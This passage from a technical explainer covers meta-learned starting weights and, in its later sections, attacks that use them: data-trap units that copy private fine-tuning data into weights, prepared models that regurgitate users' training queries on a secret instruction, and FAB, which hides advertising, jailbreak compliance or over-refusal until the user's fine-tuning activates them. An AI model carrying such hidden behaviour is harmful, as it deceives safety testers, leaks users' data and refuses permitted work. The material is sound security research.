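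The researchers trained a network with MAML as usual, then froze the body at test time so that the inner steps adjusted only the head. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one photograph per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activations before and after the inner loop, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

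These results led to two simpler methods. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") restricts the inner steps to the head during training as well as at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") discards the head after training. It then passes the labelled photographs and a new one through the body, and labels the new one according to which labelled photographs have the most similar features.

| Method | What the inner steps change at test time | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
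|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Whole network | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML with the body frozen | Head | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | Head | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

NIL takes no gradient steps at test time and performs about as well as MAML. On this benchmark, then, MAML's performance came almost entirely from the features already stored in the body.

Meta-learning still helped produce those features. When Raghu and colleagues applied the NIL procedure to different network bodies, MAML's features scored 48.4% in the 1-shot version, compared with 39.7% for features from an ordinary classifier trained on the same classes and 32.9% for those from an untrained network.

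Oh and colleagues trained MAML with a single inner step and measured its accuracy before and after that step, using five photographs per class. Before the step, the network's outputs were right 20.04% of the time, no better than guessing, but its features already gave 64.61% accuracy under the NIL procedure. After the step, the outputs were right 61.75% of the time, and the accuracy from the features was practically unchanged at 64.47%.

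The weights already contained the useful features, and the training step only had to connect them to the right output numbers. In the 1-shot version, five labels can be matched to five photographs in 120 ways, so the labels contribute less than 7 bits of information. The photographs contribute more, but mainly by indicating which stored features to use.

### Does the preparation make the body sensitive?

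If the body hardly changes in the inner loop, MAML doesn't seem to make it sensitive. *Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence against sensitivity. In a five-layer network, the inner loop's gradients for the last layer of the body shrank almost to zero as meta-training went on, so the inner loop's steps barely changed that layer.

They also give a rough argument for why this should happen. When the inner learning rate is very small, the adapted weights are almost equal to the starting weights, so the outer and inner gradients are nearly equal too. When the outer gradient vanishes, the inner gradient must therefore vanish as well.

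The argument assumes that the outer gradient becomes small on each task, which need not hold, because training can also stop when the tasks' gradients are large and cancel out. In the two-weight network, one task pulls the output up towards 1.1 and the other pulls it down towards 0.9, so their nonzero gradients average to zero. Chijiwa and colleagues accept that their argument holds only for small learning rates, and they regard a proof that MAML reuses features as an open problem.

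Two other papers suggest that how much the body changes depends on the tasks. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) reports even less change in the body on MiniImageNet than Raghu and colleagues found. But *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) shows that MAML can change a network's features a great deal if its training tasks require it. MiniImageNet tasks all involve everyday photographs, and one good set of features works for most of them, so training the outer loop on these tasks does little to favour a body that changes.

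### Forcing the body to change

Oh and colleagues reversed ANIL with BOIL ("body only update in inner loop"), which freezes the head during the inner loop and updates only the body. Since the head can't adjust to the arbitrary numbering of the classes, the inner step has to move each class's features to where the fixed head assigns them the correct label.

This works and produces a very different kind of starting point. The table gives accuracy with five photographs per class, before and after one inner step. The features were again tested with the NIL procedure.

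| Method | Outputs, before → after | Last-layer features of the body, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 20.04% → 61.75% | 64.61% → 64.47% |
| BOIL | 20.04% → 66.45% | 32.03% → 64.61% |

One training step on 25 photographs doubled the accuracy achievable with BOIL's features. Someone who examined both the features and the outputs before that step would have found little sign of the coming improvement.

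The step relied on preparation already in the weights rather than creating the ability itself. Oh and colleagues ran the same test one layer earlier, on the third of the body's four layers. BOIL's features at that layer supported 49.42% accuracy before the step and 50.12% after it, so the first three layers were already extracting useful features and barely changed. The step changed how the fourth layer used those features. Meta-learning had also prepared the weights so that such a small step would make this change useful, which an ordinary starting point would not have allowed. MAML's latent structure is a finished set of features that the head isn't using, whereas some of BOIL's lies in how the fourth layer will respond to a gradient, which a test of the features before the step can't detect.

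BOIL's strongest results came when the test tasks were unlike the training tasks. After training on photographs of cars, it scored 44.51% on MiniImageNet with five photographs per class, while MAML scored 30.64%. Oh and colleagues argue that features made for one kind of image may work poorly for another, so a network needs to be able to change its features to handle unfamiliar images.

The size of that advantage depends heavily on the settings. In the main experiments, Oh and colleagues took one inner step with a learning rate of 0.5, which is 50 times MAML's original rate. They note that these settings suit BOIL better than MAML. With the original rate and number of steps, MAML rose to 43.52% when trained on cars and tested on MiniImageNet, compared with 43.34% for BOIL. With one photograph per class, BOIL kept a small lead, 32.40% to 28.87%.

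Chijiwa and colleagues ran their own comparison with a larger network they trained on MiniImageNet. BOIL beat MAML by about four percentage points on photographs of birds and about three on cars. BOIL therefore seems to have a modest advantage on unfamiliar images, but the 14-point gap mostly reflects how poorly MAML performs with one very large step.

The runs at the original learning rate are better evidence against pure feature reuse. On MiniImageNet tasks, MAML beat ANIL by only about two points after training on MiniImageNet (64.83% to 62.59%), but by almost seven after training on cars (43.52% to 36.89%). Both methods adjust the head, so the difference comes from letting the body change, which mattered more when the stored features fitted the new tasks less well.

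BOIL also adapted sooner. At the original learning rate, it reached 58.15% accuracy after one step, when MAML's accuracy was still at chance. How quickly a model adapts therefore depends on both the step size and which weights the designer has prepared to change.

Meta-learning can prepare a network without setting the values of its weights. Chijiwa and colleagues' method, Meta-ticket, starts from a random network and meta-learns only which connections to delete. In one test, they gave every weight the same starting value, so that the pattern of deletions was the only preparation. After three inner steps on handwritten characters, with five classes and five examples of each, this network reached 71.59% accuracy, compared with about 33% for networks with random deletions.

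### How little a step may have to supply

The image experiments leave some doubt about what each step adds, because nobody can list everything in a photograph. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, used tasks simple enough to count. Each task was a rule for producing sequences that alternate between two numbers from 0 to 99, such as 5 42 5 42.

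Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned to follow a new rule in one step after MAML training on this family of rules. That step used 100 example sequences, and the networks then scored a perfect 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks that started from random weights scored 0.062 after five steps. Networks pretrained in the ordinary way on the same data also stayed below 0.1 after only a few steps.

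The family has about 10,000 rules, so picking one takes about 13 bits. The rules share everything else, including the alternation and the usual lengths of the sequences, so all of that can be in the weights from the start. A single training step turned a network that followed no particular rule into one that followed the chosen rule exactly, and 13 bits would have been enough to specify the change.

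Tenenbaum and McCoy then took the adapted weights for the rule "1, 5", added those for "2, 6" and subtracted those for "2, 5". The resulting network produced sequences of 1 and 6, although it had not been trained on that rule. Across 100 such combinations, the average score was again 1.00. Each update evidently has one part that sets the first number and another that sets the second, and the parts can be recombined. On a harder family of rules involving odd and even counts, the transformers scored only 0.79.

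The arithmetic failed completely when the weights came from different meta-learned starting points. Tenenbaum and McCoy therefore argue that the preparation lies partly in the weights that a network can reach by further training, not only in its starting weights. This distinction is fairly small, because the starting weights and the update rule together determine which weights result from training on any batch. Still, someone who studied only how the starting network behaves would miss the orderly set of behaviours one step away from it. Tenenbaum and McCoy add that they have not yet shown that this orderliness causes the fast learning.

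### Meta-learned starting points in language models

Most of the work on MAML's image benchmarks dates from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Large language models can now pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use meta-learned starting points for more specific purposes.

One use of meta-learning is adapting a model to individual users, each of whom supplies little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies MAML to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each user counts as a task, and the outer loop looks for a starting point from which a few of a user's preferences are enough to train a personal reward model. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* also targets personalisation. It reduces the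 computing resources needed by working with low-rank additions to the weights, as LoRA does.

The inner loop can work without gradients. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) studies agents that learn by trial and error, which need new trial runs for every inner step. It replaces those steps with a single adjustment computed from a written instruction, on the grounds that the outer loop does the real learning. This is similar to ANIL and NIL, where most of the inner loop also turned out to be unnecessary.

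*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) kept the gradient steps and applied them to much larger models, with up to 3 billion weights. These models continue training while they process a text, taking a gradient step after every thousand or so tokens (words or pieces of words) on predicting the tokens just processed. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore involves about 128 steps. The outer loop optimises the starting weights so that these steps most improve predictions of the text that follows.

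Tandon and colleagues computed full second derivatives instead of using the first-order shortcut, showing that this is feasible at this size. Their inner loop updates only one kind of layer, in the last quarter of the network, because also updating the attention layers made the outer loop unstable. At 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-weight model predicted text better than a standard transformer that attends to every earlier token, and it ran 2.7 times as fast.

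In a smaller experiment in the same work, Tandon and colleagues isolated the effect of the preparation. They removed the attention layers from a transformer, so it could see only the latest token, and then updated its weights with a gradient step after each token it read. These steps improved its predictions only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the outer loop had prepared the starting weights for those steps, the network did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

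## Can a single step write new information into prepared weights?

A training step needs only about 13 bits of information to select one of 10,000 number rules already prepared in the weights. But a made-up name or a stranger's private photograph can't be in the weights beforehand, so a step that stores either has to get it from the training data. The preparation can only affect how well the weights store it.

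### Making a step do the work of a prompt

A developer can give a language model a new fact by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it. For a single short text, the prompt usually works much better. If the prompt includes the sentence "Bob works at Best Buy", the model can answer whether Bob works at an electronics shop, but it has to process the text again for every question. Fine-tuning avoids this, but a model fine-tuned on one sentence often fails to apply the fact when the wording changes.

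Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, looked for starting weights from which one gradient step on a text has the same effect as placing the text in the prompt. They worked with Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model with about a billion weights. The method follows MAML but gives the outer loop a different target. Each round goes as follows:

1. Give a fixed copy of the original model a text and a question about it. Record its answer and the probabilities it assigns to each next word.
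2. Copy the starting weights and take one step of plain gradient descent on predicting the text. The question plays no part in this step.
3. Ask the updated copy the question without the text, and measure how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones.
4. Adjust the starting weights to narrow that gap, then discard the copy.

The outer loop therefore minimises

sum over texts of: gap between (original model with the text in its prompt) and (starting weights − learning rate × gradient on the text, with no text in the prompt) + *λ* × ordinary prediction loss

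The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The last term penalises starting weights that predict general text badly, and *λ* scales that penalty.

This procedure doesn't need correct answers, because the original model supplies the targets. Zhang and colleagues also tried using correct answers as targets and got nearly the same results. The SQuAD and WikiText scores below for meta-trained models come from that second version.

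### Four tasks

| Task | Text used for the gradient step | What the model must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Character Description | An invented fact, with the description before the name | Complete a reworded description with the name |
| Reversal Curse | An invented fact, with the name before the description | Complete the description with the name |
| SQuAD | A passage | Answer a question about the passage |
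| WikiText | The first part of an excerpt | Predict how the excerpt goes on |

The first two tasks had 5,000 training examples each, SQuAD had about 82,000 and WikiText had about 344,000. Before meta-training, Zhang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on each dataset to teach it the format, so merely learning how to phrase answers during meta-training would produce no gain.

On Character Description, the meta-trained model reached very high accuracy after one step. Since the facts were invented, the model must have got the names from the step. These are the scores on the two harder datasets:

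| Starting weights | How the model receives the text | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not at all | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Original | One step | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Meta-trained, all weights | One step | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| Meta-trained, rank-1 change only | One step | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Original with a new LoRA adapter | One step on the adapter | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| Original with a meta-trained LoRA adapter | One step on the adapter | 72.0% | 38.3% |
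| Original | In the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |

On SQuAD, full meta-training closed 28% of the gap between the score after an ordinary training step and the score with the text in the prompt. On WikiText it closed 58%, but this figure overstates the benefit, because an ordinary step left the original model scoring lower than it did without the text. Compared with that no-text score, a step on the meta-trained model gained about 4 points and the prompt gained 10.

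The gains depend on what the text says. When Zhang and colleagues took the step on an irrelevant passage, the SQuAD score dropped to 29.7%, and the WikiText score fell almost to zero. In one example, the question was which Scottish city the V&A museum had chosen for a new gallery. The original model and the meta-trained model both answered Edinburgh at first. After a step on the relevant passage, only the meta-trained model switched to the correct answer, Dundee.

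### A very small change to the starting weights

In the table's most surprising result, the outer loop could make only a rank-1 change to each weight matrix, although the inner step could still change every weight. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, that leaves the outer loop 4,000 numbers to adjust instead of 4 million. Yet the model scored as well as one in which the outer loop had adjusted every weight.

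Those few numbers contain no information about the test passages, which the model had not seen. They change how a gradient step on a new passage affects the network's answers. A slight adjustment was enough to bring out the ability to learn from a single step, so the original model must already have been close to having it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning amplifies features a model has but hardly uses. However, a rank-1 change only matched full meta-training, which itself performed far below prompting, and closing the rest of the gap might take a larger change.

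A meta-trained LoRA adapter did better still on SQuAD, at 72.0%, with the inner step restricted to the adapter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevents overfitting, which would help most on SQuAD because it has less data than WikiText. Meta-training may also help by setting the directions in which the first step can change the model's weights. In a standard new adapter, one matrix starts at zero and the other is random. The first step changes only the zero matrix, so the random one determines those directions.

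### Where the imitation falls short

Reversed facts were harder than reworded ones. Language models that learn "A is B" from fine-tuning often can't complete "B is", a failure known as the reversal curse. Meta-training substantially improved the score on reversed facts, but that score stayed below the one on Character Description.

On whole passages, even the best version scored almost 16 points below the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, since the loss was still falling when they ran out of training examples, so the length of the passages may not be the main reason. Their count of individual answers fits this explanation. On passages from the meta-training set, the model got 34.7% of questions wrong before the step and right after it, compared with 12.8% on new passages, so much of what the outer loop learned did not carry over.

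The preparation was also narrow. After one step on a batch of 16 passages, the model that Zhang and colleagues meta-trained on single passages scored 39.6%, below the original model's 42.6%. Meta-training on batches of 16 raised the score only to 46.6%. The ability did not transfer between datasets either. A model meta-trained on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD's format scored 47.8% on SQuAD after one step, about the same as the 47.3% without meta-training.

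### A unit that stores its input

Prompt imitation spreads a text over many weights in a form the network can use. The "data trap" in *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) is much cruder and more exact. It is a single unit that copies one training example into its own weights and then switches off. An attacker publishes a model containing the trap, waits for someone to fine-tune it on private data, and reads the data out of the finished weights.

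The trap is an ordinary ReLU unit, with one weight for each number in its input and a bias, which is a weight that adds a constant:

output = max(0, weights · input + bias)

When the total inside the brackets is positive, the unit is on, and its gradients are

gradient for the weights = error signal × input

gradient for the bias = error signal

The error signal at the unit's output is a single number, so one step of plain SGD changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the input. The change in the bias gives that multiple.

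Suppose the input is the pair 0.2 and 0.7, the error signal is 50 and the learning rate is 0.01. The starting weights are arbitrary, except that they make the unit barely active.

| | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Gradient | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Change | −0.1 | −0.35 | −0.5 |
| After the step | 0.4 | 0.65 | −1.25 |

An attacker who kept the original weights can recover the input exactly by subtracting them from the new weights and dividing each difference by the change in the bias. Here, −0.1 / −0.5 = 0.2 and −0.35 / −0.5 = 0.7, which are the two input values. The learning rate and the error signal cancel, so the attacker doesn't need to know either. The same method works for an input of 3,000 numbers.

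The attacker sees the weights only at the end of fine-tuning, perhaps thousands of steps later, so the trap must also keep later steps from overwriting the captured input. In the example, the total on that input was 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.75 = 0.05 before the step. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total after the step is 0.4 + 0.65 − 1.25 = −0.2. The unit is now off for every such input and gets no gradient, so later steps don't change its weights. Feng and Tramèr compare the trap to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

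### Making the trap shut

The trap shuts only if the error signal is positive and large. To make it large, Feng and Tramèr connect the trap to the network's output through a very large weight, between 500 and 1,000 in their smallest network. When the trap fires, its output overwhelms the rest of the network's, so the predicted class is more or less random and usually wrong. Lowering the trap's output would then lower the loss, so the error signal is positive and the step shuts the trap.

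If the random class happens to be the correct one, the error signal is negative and the step makes the trap more likely to fire. The trap then keeps firing on later examples, so the weights store them on top of the first. This happens to about one trap in ten with ten classes, and about one in 1,000 with 1,000 classes.

The big weight makes the slope so steep that a step of plain SGD changes the trap's own weights substantially, even at a low learning rate. Adam would remove this effect, and most of the stored data would be lost. On Adam's first step, both weights and the bias in the example would move by the same amount, so dividing each weight's change by the bias's change would give 1 for any pair of positive inputs.

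### What the traps caught

In their simplest test, Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a three-layer network and trained it on 10,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained it for 20 passes in batches of 64, or about 3,100 steps. Most of the images they recovered after training were indistinguishable from the originals.

A trap has to fire on at least one example in the dataset, but preferably not on two in the same batch. If two examples in a batch trigger it, the step stores their weighted average. With equal error signals, the pairs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1) would be stored as (0.5, 0.4), and two photographs would be superimposed. Feng and Tramèr set each trap's bias so that about ten of the 10,000 photographs could trigger it. A wide range of settings works, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the user's data.

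Traps also worked in transformers. Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from an image model fine-tuned on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. They also recovered questions from BERT, an early language model, such as "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" In one list of 16 reconstructions, 13 contain a complete training question, often followed by a few stray words. The other three are blends or have no clear match.

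Feng and Tramèr had to remove some of the image model's layers and features to make room for the traps, which lowered its accuracy on new Caltech photographs from 95.0% to 91.3%. Adding the traps lowered it further, to 82.6%. In a transformer, a trap that fails to shut can also ruin the model, because the trap's large gradients spread into the useful weights. Feng and Tramèr report results only from runs in which the model stayed usable, reasoning that a user whose training collapsed would try again.

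An attacker can recover a captured photograph from the small network by querying it, without seeing its weights. A trap that is shut for ordinary inputs still switches on for extreme ones. In the two-number example, it switches on again when the first input passes 3.125 and the second is 0, because 0.4 × 3.125 = 1.25. By finding that point for each input in turn, the attacker learns the weights up to a constant factor, which is enough to reveal the photograph. The attack took fewer than 10,000 queries.

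### Later work on stealing fine-tuning data

Plain SGD is now an unusual choice for fine-tuning a language model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AdamW. It studies federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting weights to a central server. A dishonest server can plant traps in the small add-on module that the organisations train.

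AdamW mixes the gradients from many steps, so Shi and colleagues arranged for each unit to respond to at most one example in the whole local run. Even then, the update preserves little more than the sign of each gradient entry. Texts recovered after training with SGD were nearly perfect, while those recovered after AdamW contained scattered wrong words. Across four language models, including Llama 3.2, the attack recovered 59–79% of the examples in most settings and 53% in the lowest. The attack required at least twice as many units as examples, but it barely affected accuracy.

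*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates data theft without any special units. Before releasing a model, the attacker uses 5,000 of their own queries to train it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a user query from its training data that begins with a given word. Another developer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 queries, more than 99% of which are not in the attacker's set. When the attacker gives the fine-tuned model the secret instruction, it produces the developer's queries.

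Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. Without inside knowledge, they recovered at most 76.3% of the 5,000 queries verbatim. When they knew which words the queries began with, they recovered up to 94.9%. To do this, they sampled 2,000 responses for each opening word they tried.

Using the same instruction on one of the 7-billion-weight models, Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the queries with the preparation and 9.1% without it. They explain that the model memorises the queries during the developer's own training. Several popular training programs compute the loss on the user's queries as well as on the responses, so any model fine-tuned this way learns the queries to some extent. The preparation adds a way for the model to output them in reply to an instruction.

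Unlike a data trap, this method relies on a whole fine-tuning run and gives no guarantee for any single example. More passes through the data can make extraction easier. The method is also hard to notice. When the secret instruction was a nonsense phrase, using that phrase still recovered 35.9% of the queries, but a plain English request recovered only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% recovered from an unprepared model.

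### How this fits the limit on added information

Data traps offer an easy check of the information inequality, by which a step adds essentially no more information than its batch contains. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The trap that stores it has 3,073 weights, which take up about 98,000 bits in 32-bit format, about four times what the photograph needs. If all 64 traps worked, they would hold at most 1.6 million bits, less than 1% of the data in the 10,000 photographs. No choice of starting weights could make a step store a photograph that was missing from its batch.

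Prompt imitation also stays well within the limit. A step on an 800-character passage can add at most about 6,400 bits, and a billion weights have ample room for that. The original model scored 11 points lower on SQuAD after a step on the same passage. Both models had the same amount of information available, so the gain must come from how the prepared network learned from it.

Ordinary weights can also absorb a text almost completely, though in an inconvenient form. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an earlier attack, DAGER, that recovers text from gradients by testing which words are consistent with them, without needing a tampered model. With LoRA, however, DAGER works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of the thin matrices, which is typically between 1 and 64. Sami and colleagues got past this limit by preparing the model so that the adapters in different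 layers each captured different tokens.

A limit that holds for all starting weights can be loose for ordinary weights but much tighter for prepared ones. Feng and Tramèr showed this for differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The method guarantees a maximum on how much the finished model can reveal about whether a given example was in the data. Many developers had accepted weak guarantees because they expected the real leakage to be far below that maximum. Feng and Tramèr prepared weights so that one target example's gradient fell almost entirely on a few chosen weights, and the calculated leakage was between 64% and 73% of the maximum.

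## Can a behaviour be hidden so that a user's own fine-tuning switches it on?

A data trap uses a user's training run to steal the training data. An attacker might instead want that run to change how the model behaves. In the gate example, one step on harmless data switched on a stored behaviour *h*, but the network was a toy, and its designer wrote the weights by hand and knew roughly what the user's data would be. A working language model is much harder to prepare, because the attacker has to find suitable weights by training and doesn't know what the user will train on.

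Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, showed that a behaviour can be hidden in this way in small language models. Their method, FAB ("finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors"), produces a model that passes ordinary tests when the user downloads it but misbehaves after the user fine-tunes it on clean data.

### What the attacker does and doesn't control

The attacker starts with an open-weight model, trains it further and uploads the result to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. People who test the upload find that its answers and safety record are normal. A user then downloads the model and fine-tunes it for their own purposes. The attacker doesn't see the user's data, doesn't control the training settings and does nothing more after the upload.

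In FAB, the user's own training on clean data triggers the planted behaviour. The usual kind of backdoor instead requires a secret trigger in the model's input, such as an odd phrase, and data poisoning requires the attacker to slip bad examples into the training set. An earlier version of the work, *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), called the planted behaviour a "backdoor", although the prompt doesn't need to contain anything unusual.

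### Three terms in one loss

The attacker's training lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = *r* × (difference from a clean model) + *m* × (misbehaviour loss after simulated fine-tuning) + *n* × (misbehaviour loss after random noise)

The misbehaviour loss is low when the model gives the kind of answer the attacker wants, such as one that advertises a product.

The first term penalises any difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of a clean model. This keeps the planted behaviour out of the released model and preserves the model's general abilities.

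The second term trains the model to misbehave after fine-tuning. To compute it, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general instructions and answers, and measures the copy's misbehaviour loss. This is MAML's inner loop with a different goal, and Gloaguen and colleagues use the first-order approximation to limit the computation.

**Misbehave after noise.** The third term adds random noise to the weights and measures the misbehaviour loss again. The simulated fine-tuning covers only one dataset and one set of training choices, and noise also moves the weights in directions that the simulation would not.

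These goals are compatible because the first term rewards good behaviour at the released weights, while the other two reward bad behaviour at nearby weights.

Snapshots from the attacker's training of Llama 3.2 1B suggest that the model learned to advertise openly before the behaviour became hidden. After 500 rounds, it advertised in 11.2% of its answers without any fine-tuning by a user, and fine-tuning didn't raise the rate. After 1,000 rounds, the rate before fine-tuning had dropped to 0.9%, while the rate after fine-tuning had risen to between 15.2% and 54.9%, depending on the user's data.

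### What appeared after 2,000 steps

Gloaguen and colleagues simulated a user's fine-tuning with settings close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software. Each run took 2,000 steps on batches of 32 examples. The four public datasets covered general instructions (AlpacaGPT4), programming (CodeAlpaca), mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) and questions about medical research (PubMedQA).

They planted three behaviours. The first was to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. When asked how to get around without a car, one fine-tuned model suggested public transport and added that many restaurants near the stations have McDonald's. The second was to comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The third was to refuse harmless requests with a feeble excuse (over-refusal).

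The table gives the attack success rate, the share of responses in which the planted behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
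| Same model, unmodified | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Same model, unmodified | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Over-refusal, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Over-refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

Models without the preparation mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of their answers after the same fine-tuning. The advertising therefore came almost entirely from the prepared weights rather than the users' data, and fine-tuning activated it.

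Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards, so the jailbreak results need to be compared with those of unmodified models. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the jailbreak rate from 4.4% to 24.2% for the unmodified 3B model and from 3.1% to 94.7% for the prepared one. The preparation accounts for most of the prepared model's increase. Before fine-tuning, the prepared model would have appeared slightly safer in a safety test.

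Over-refusal was much weaker. Gloaguen and colleagues expected it to be difficult because most fine-tuning data consist of helpful answers, which train the model not to refuse. But the weakness partly reflects their settings. When they varied the weight on the first term of the loss, one value gave versions of Phi-2 that refused 5.0% of harmless requests before fine-tuning and 83.4% after fine-tuning on mathematics. With much too little weight on that term, the models refused 95.8% before fine-tuning, so the behaviour wasn't hidden. With too much, the behaviour largely failed to appear.

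A hidden behaviour can also require a conventional trigger as well as fine-tuning. In one version of Llama 3.2 1B, a particular word in the prompt had no effect before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model advertised in 40.1–68.1% of its answers when the prompt contained that word, and in at most 0.4% when it didn't.

### Hundreds of steps, not one

Gloaguen and colleagues report that the behaviour hidden by FAB emerges after a few hundred of the user's fine-tuning steps. That can be a small part of a whole training run, but it is not evidence that one gradient step can switch on a hidden behaviour in a language model.

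The number of steps the attacker simulates also affects the result. Gloaguen and colleagues varied this number in the advertising attack on Llama 3.2 1B, then fine-tuned each resulting model for the usual 2,000 steps.

| Simulated steps in each round | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 35.3% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
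| 50 | 40.1% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 20.3% | 34.0% |

Simulating one step of fine-tuning produced almost none of the hidden behaviour, and simulating five did little better, possibly because the weights have hardly moved by then. The first term of the loss trains the model not to advertise at the starting weights, while the second trains it to advertise at nearly the same weights, so the two terms largely cancel. A longer simulation moves the weights further from where they started. The experiments don't test this explanation, and a method that kept the second derivatives might do better with very short simulations.

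The simulated fine-tuning could be much shorter than the user's. Its 50 steps used one example each, for a total of 50, while the user's 2,000 steps used 64,000. In some cases, the behaviour also persisted when the user trained for longer. On medical questions, its average rate fell from 43.6% after 2,000 steps to 31.1% after 10,000. On mathematics, it fell further, from 26.1% to 8.2%.

### How much depends on the user's settings

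Gloaguen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested FAB's robustness, although they describe it as strongly robust and conclude that it works in most realistic configurations. They repeated each run five times with Llama 3.2 1B and the advertising behaviour, changing one setting at a time.

| User's setting | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: AdamW, all weights, learning rate 0.00005 | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
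| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SGD | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adafactor, another optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Gradual start, then a linear decrease | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Gradual start, then a cosine decrease | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |

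In the table, only six of the 27 results outside the standard run are above 10%. Halving or doubling the learning rate is a routine choice, but doubling it cut the behaviour's rate on medical questions from 43.6% to 0.6%. Using LoRA, another common choice, reduced it to 8.8%.

The attack is more dangerous than it looks from this count. The standard row is close to what a user gets by leaving the software's settings alone, so it probably describes a fair number of real runs. An unprepared model almost never mentions McDonald's, so even 3% or 4% is a real effect. Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that an attacker doesn't need every run to succeed. If the model is popular, the attack can fail for most of the people who download it and still affect many others.

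The pattern across learning rates is consistent with a small region of weights where the model behaves well, surrounded by weights where it misbehaves. A low rate may never move the model out of that region, while a high one may overwrite the planted behaviour as well as its disguise. This could also explain the SGD result, since SGD's steps shrink with the gradient and may hardly move the weights at a learning rate chosen for AdamW. Starting training with very small steps more than halved how often the behaviour appeared on medical questions, so full-sized steps early in the run seem to help activate it.

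Much of the robustness that FAB does have comes from the noise term. Without it, the model advertised in 10.8% of answers after the standard run on medical questions, instead of 43.6%. Noise also helped with kinds of training that the attacker hadn't simulated. Under DPO, which trains on preferences between answers, the rate was 12.0% with the full method and 0.8% without noise. In distillation, where the model learns to match another model's word probabilities, the full method reached between 6.7% and 17.0%. Noise was not enough by itself, since models that the attacker trained with noise but no simulated fine-tuning advertised in at most 0.2% of answers after a user's run.

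### Which data switch it on

The user's data can suppress the behaviour. In both advertising models, fine-tuning on general instructions left the rate of advertising below 1%. Those data consist of everyday questions, which the model would have answered with advertising, paired with ordinary answers, so they train it not to advertise. Mathematics problems and medical abstracts don't conflict with the planted behaviour in this way. A user who fine-tunes on a narrow subject and tests the model only on that subject could easily miss changes in its other answers.

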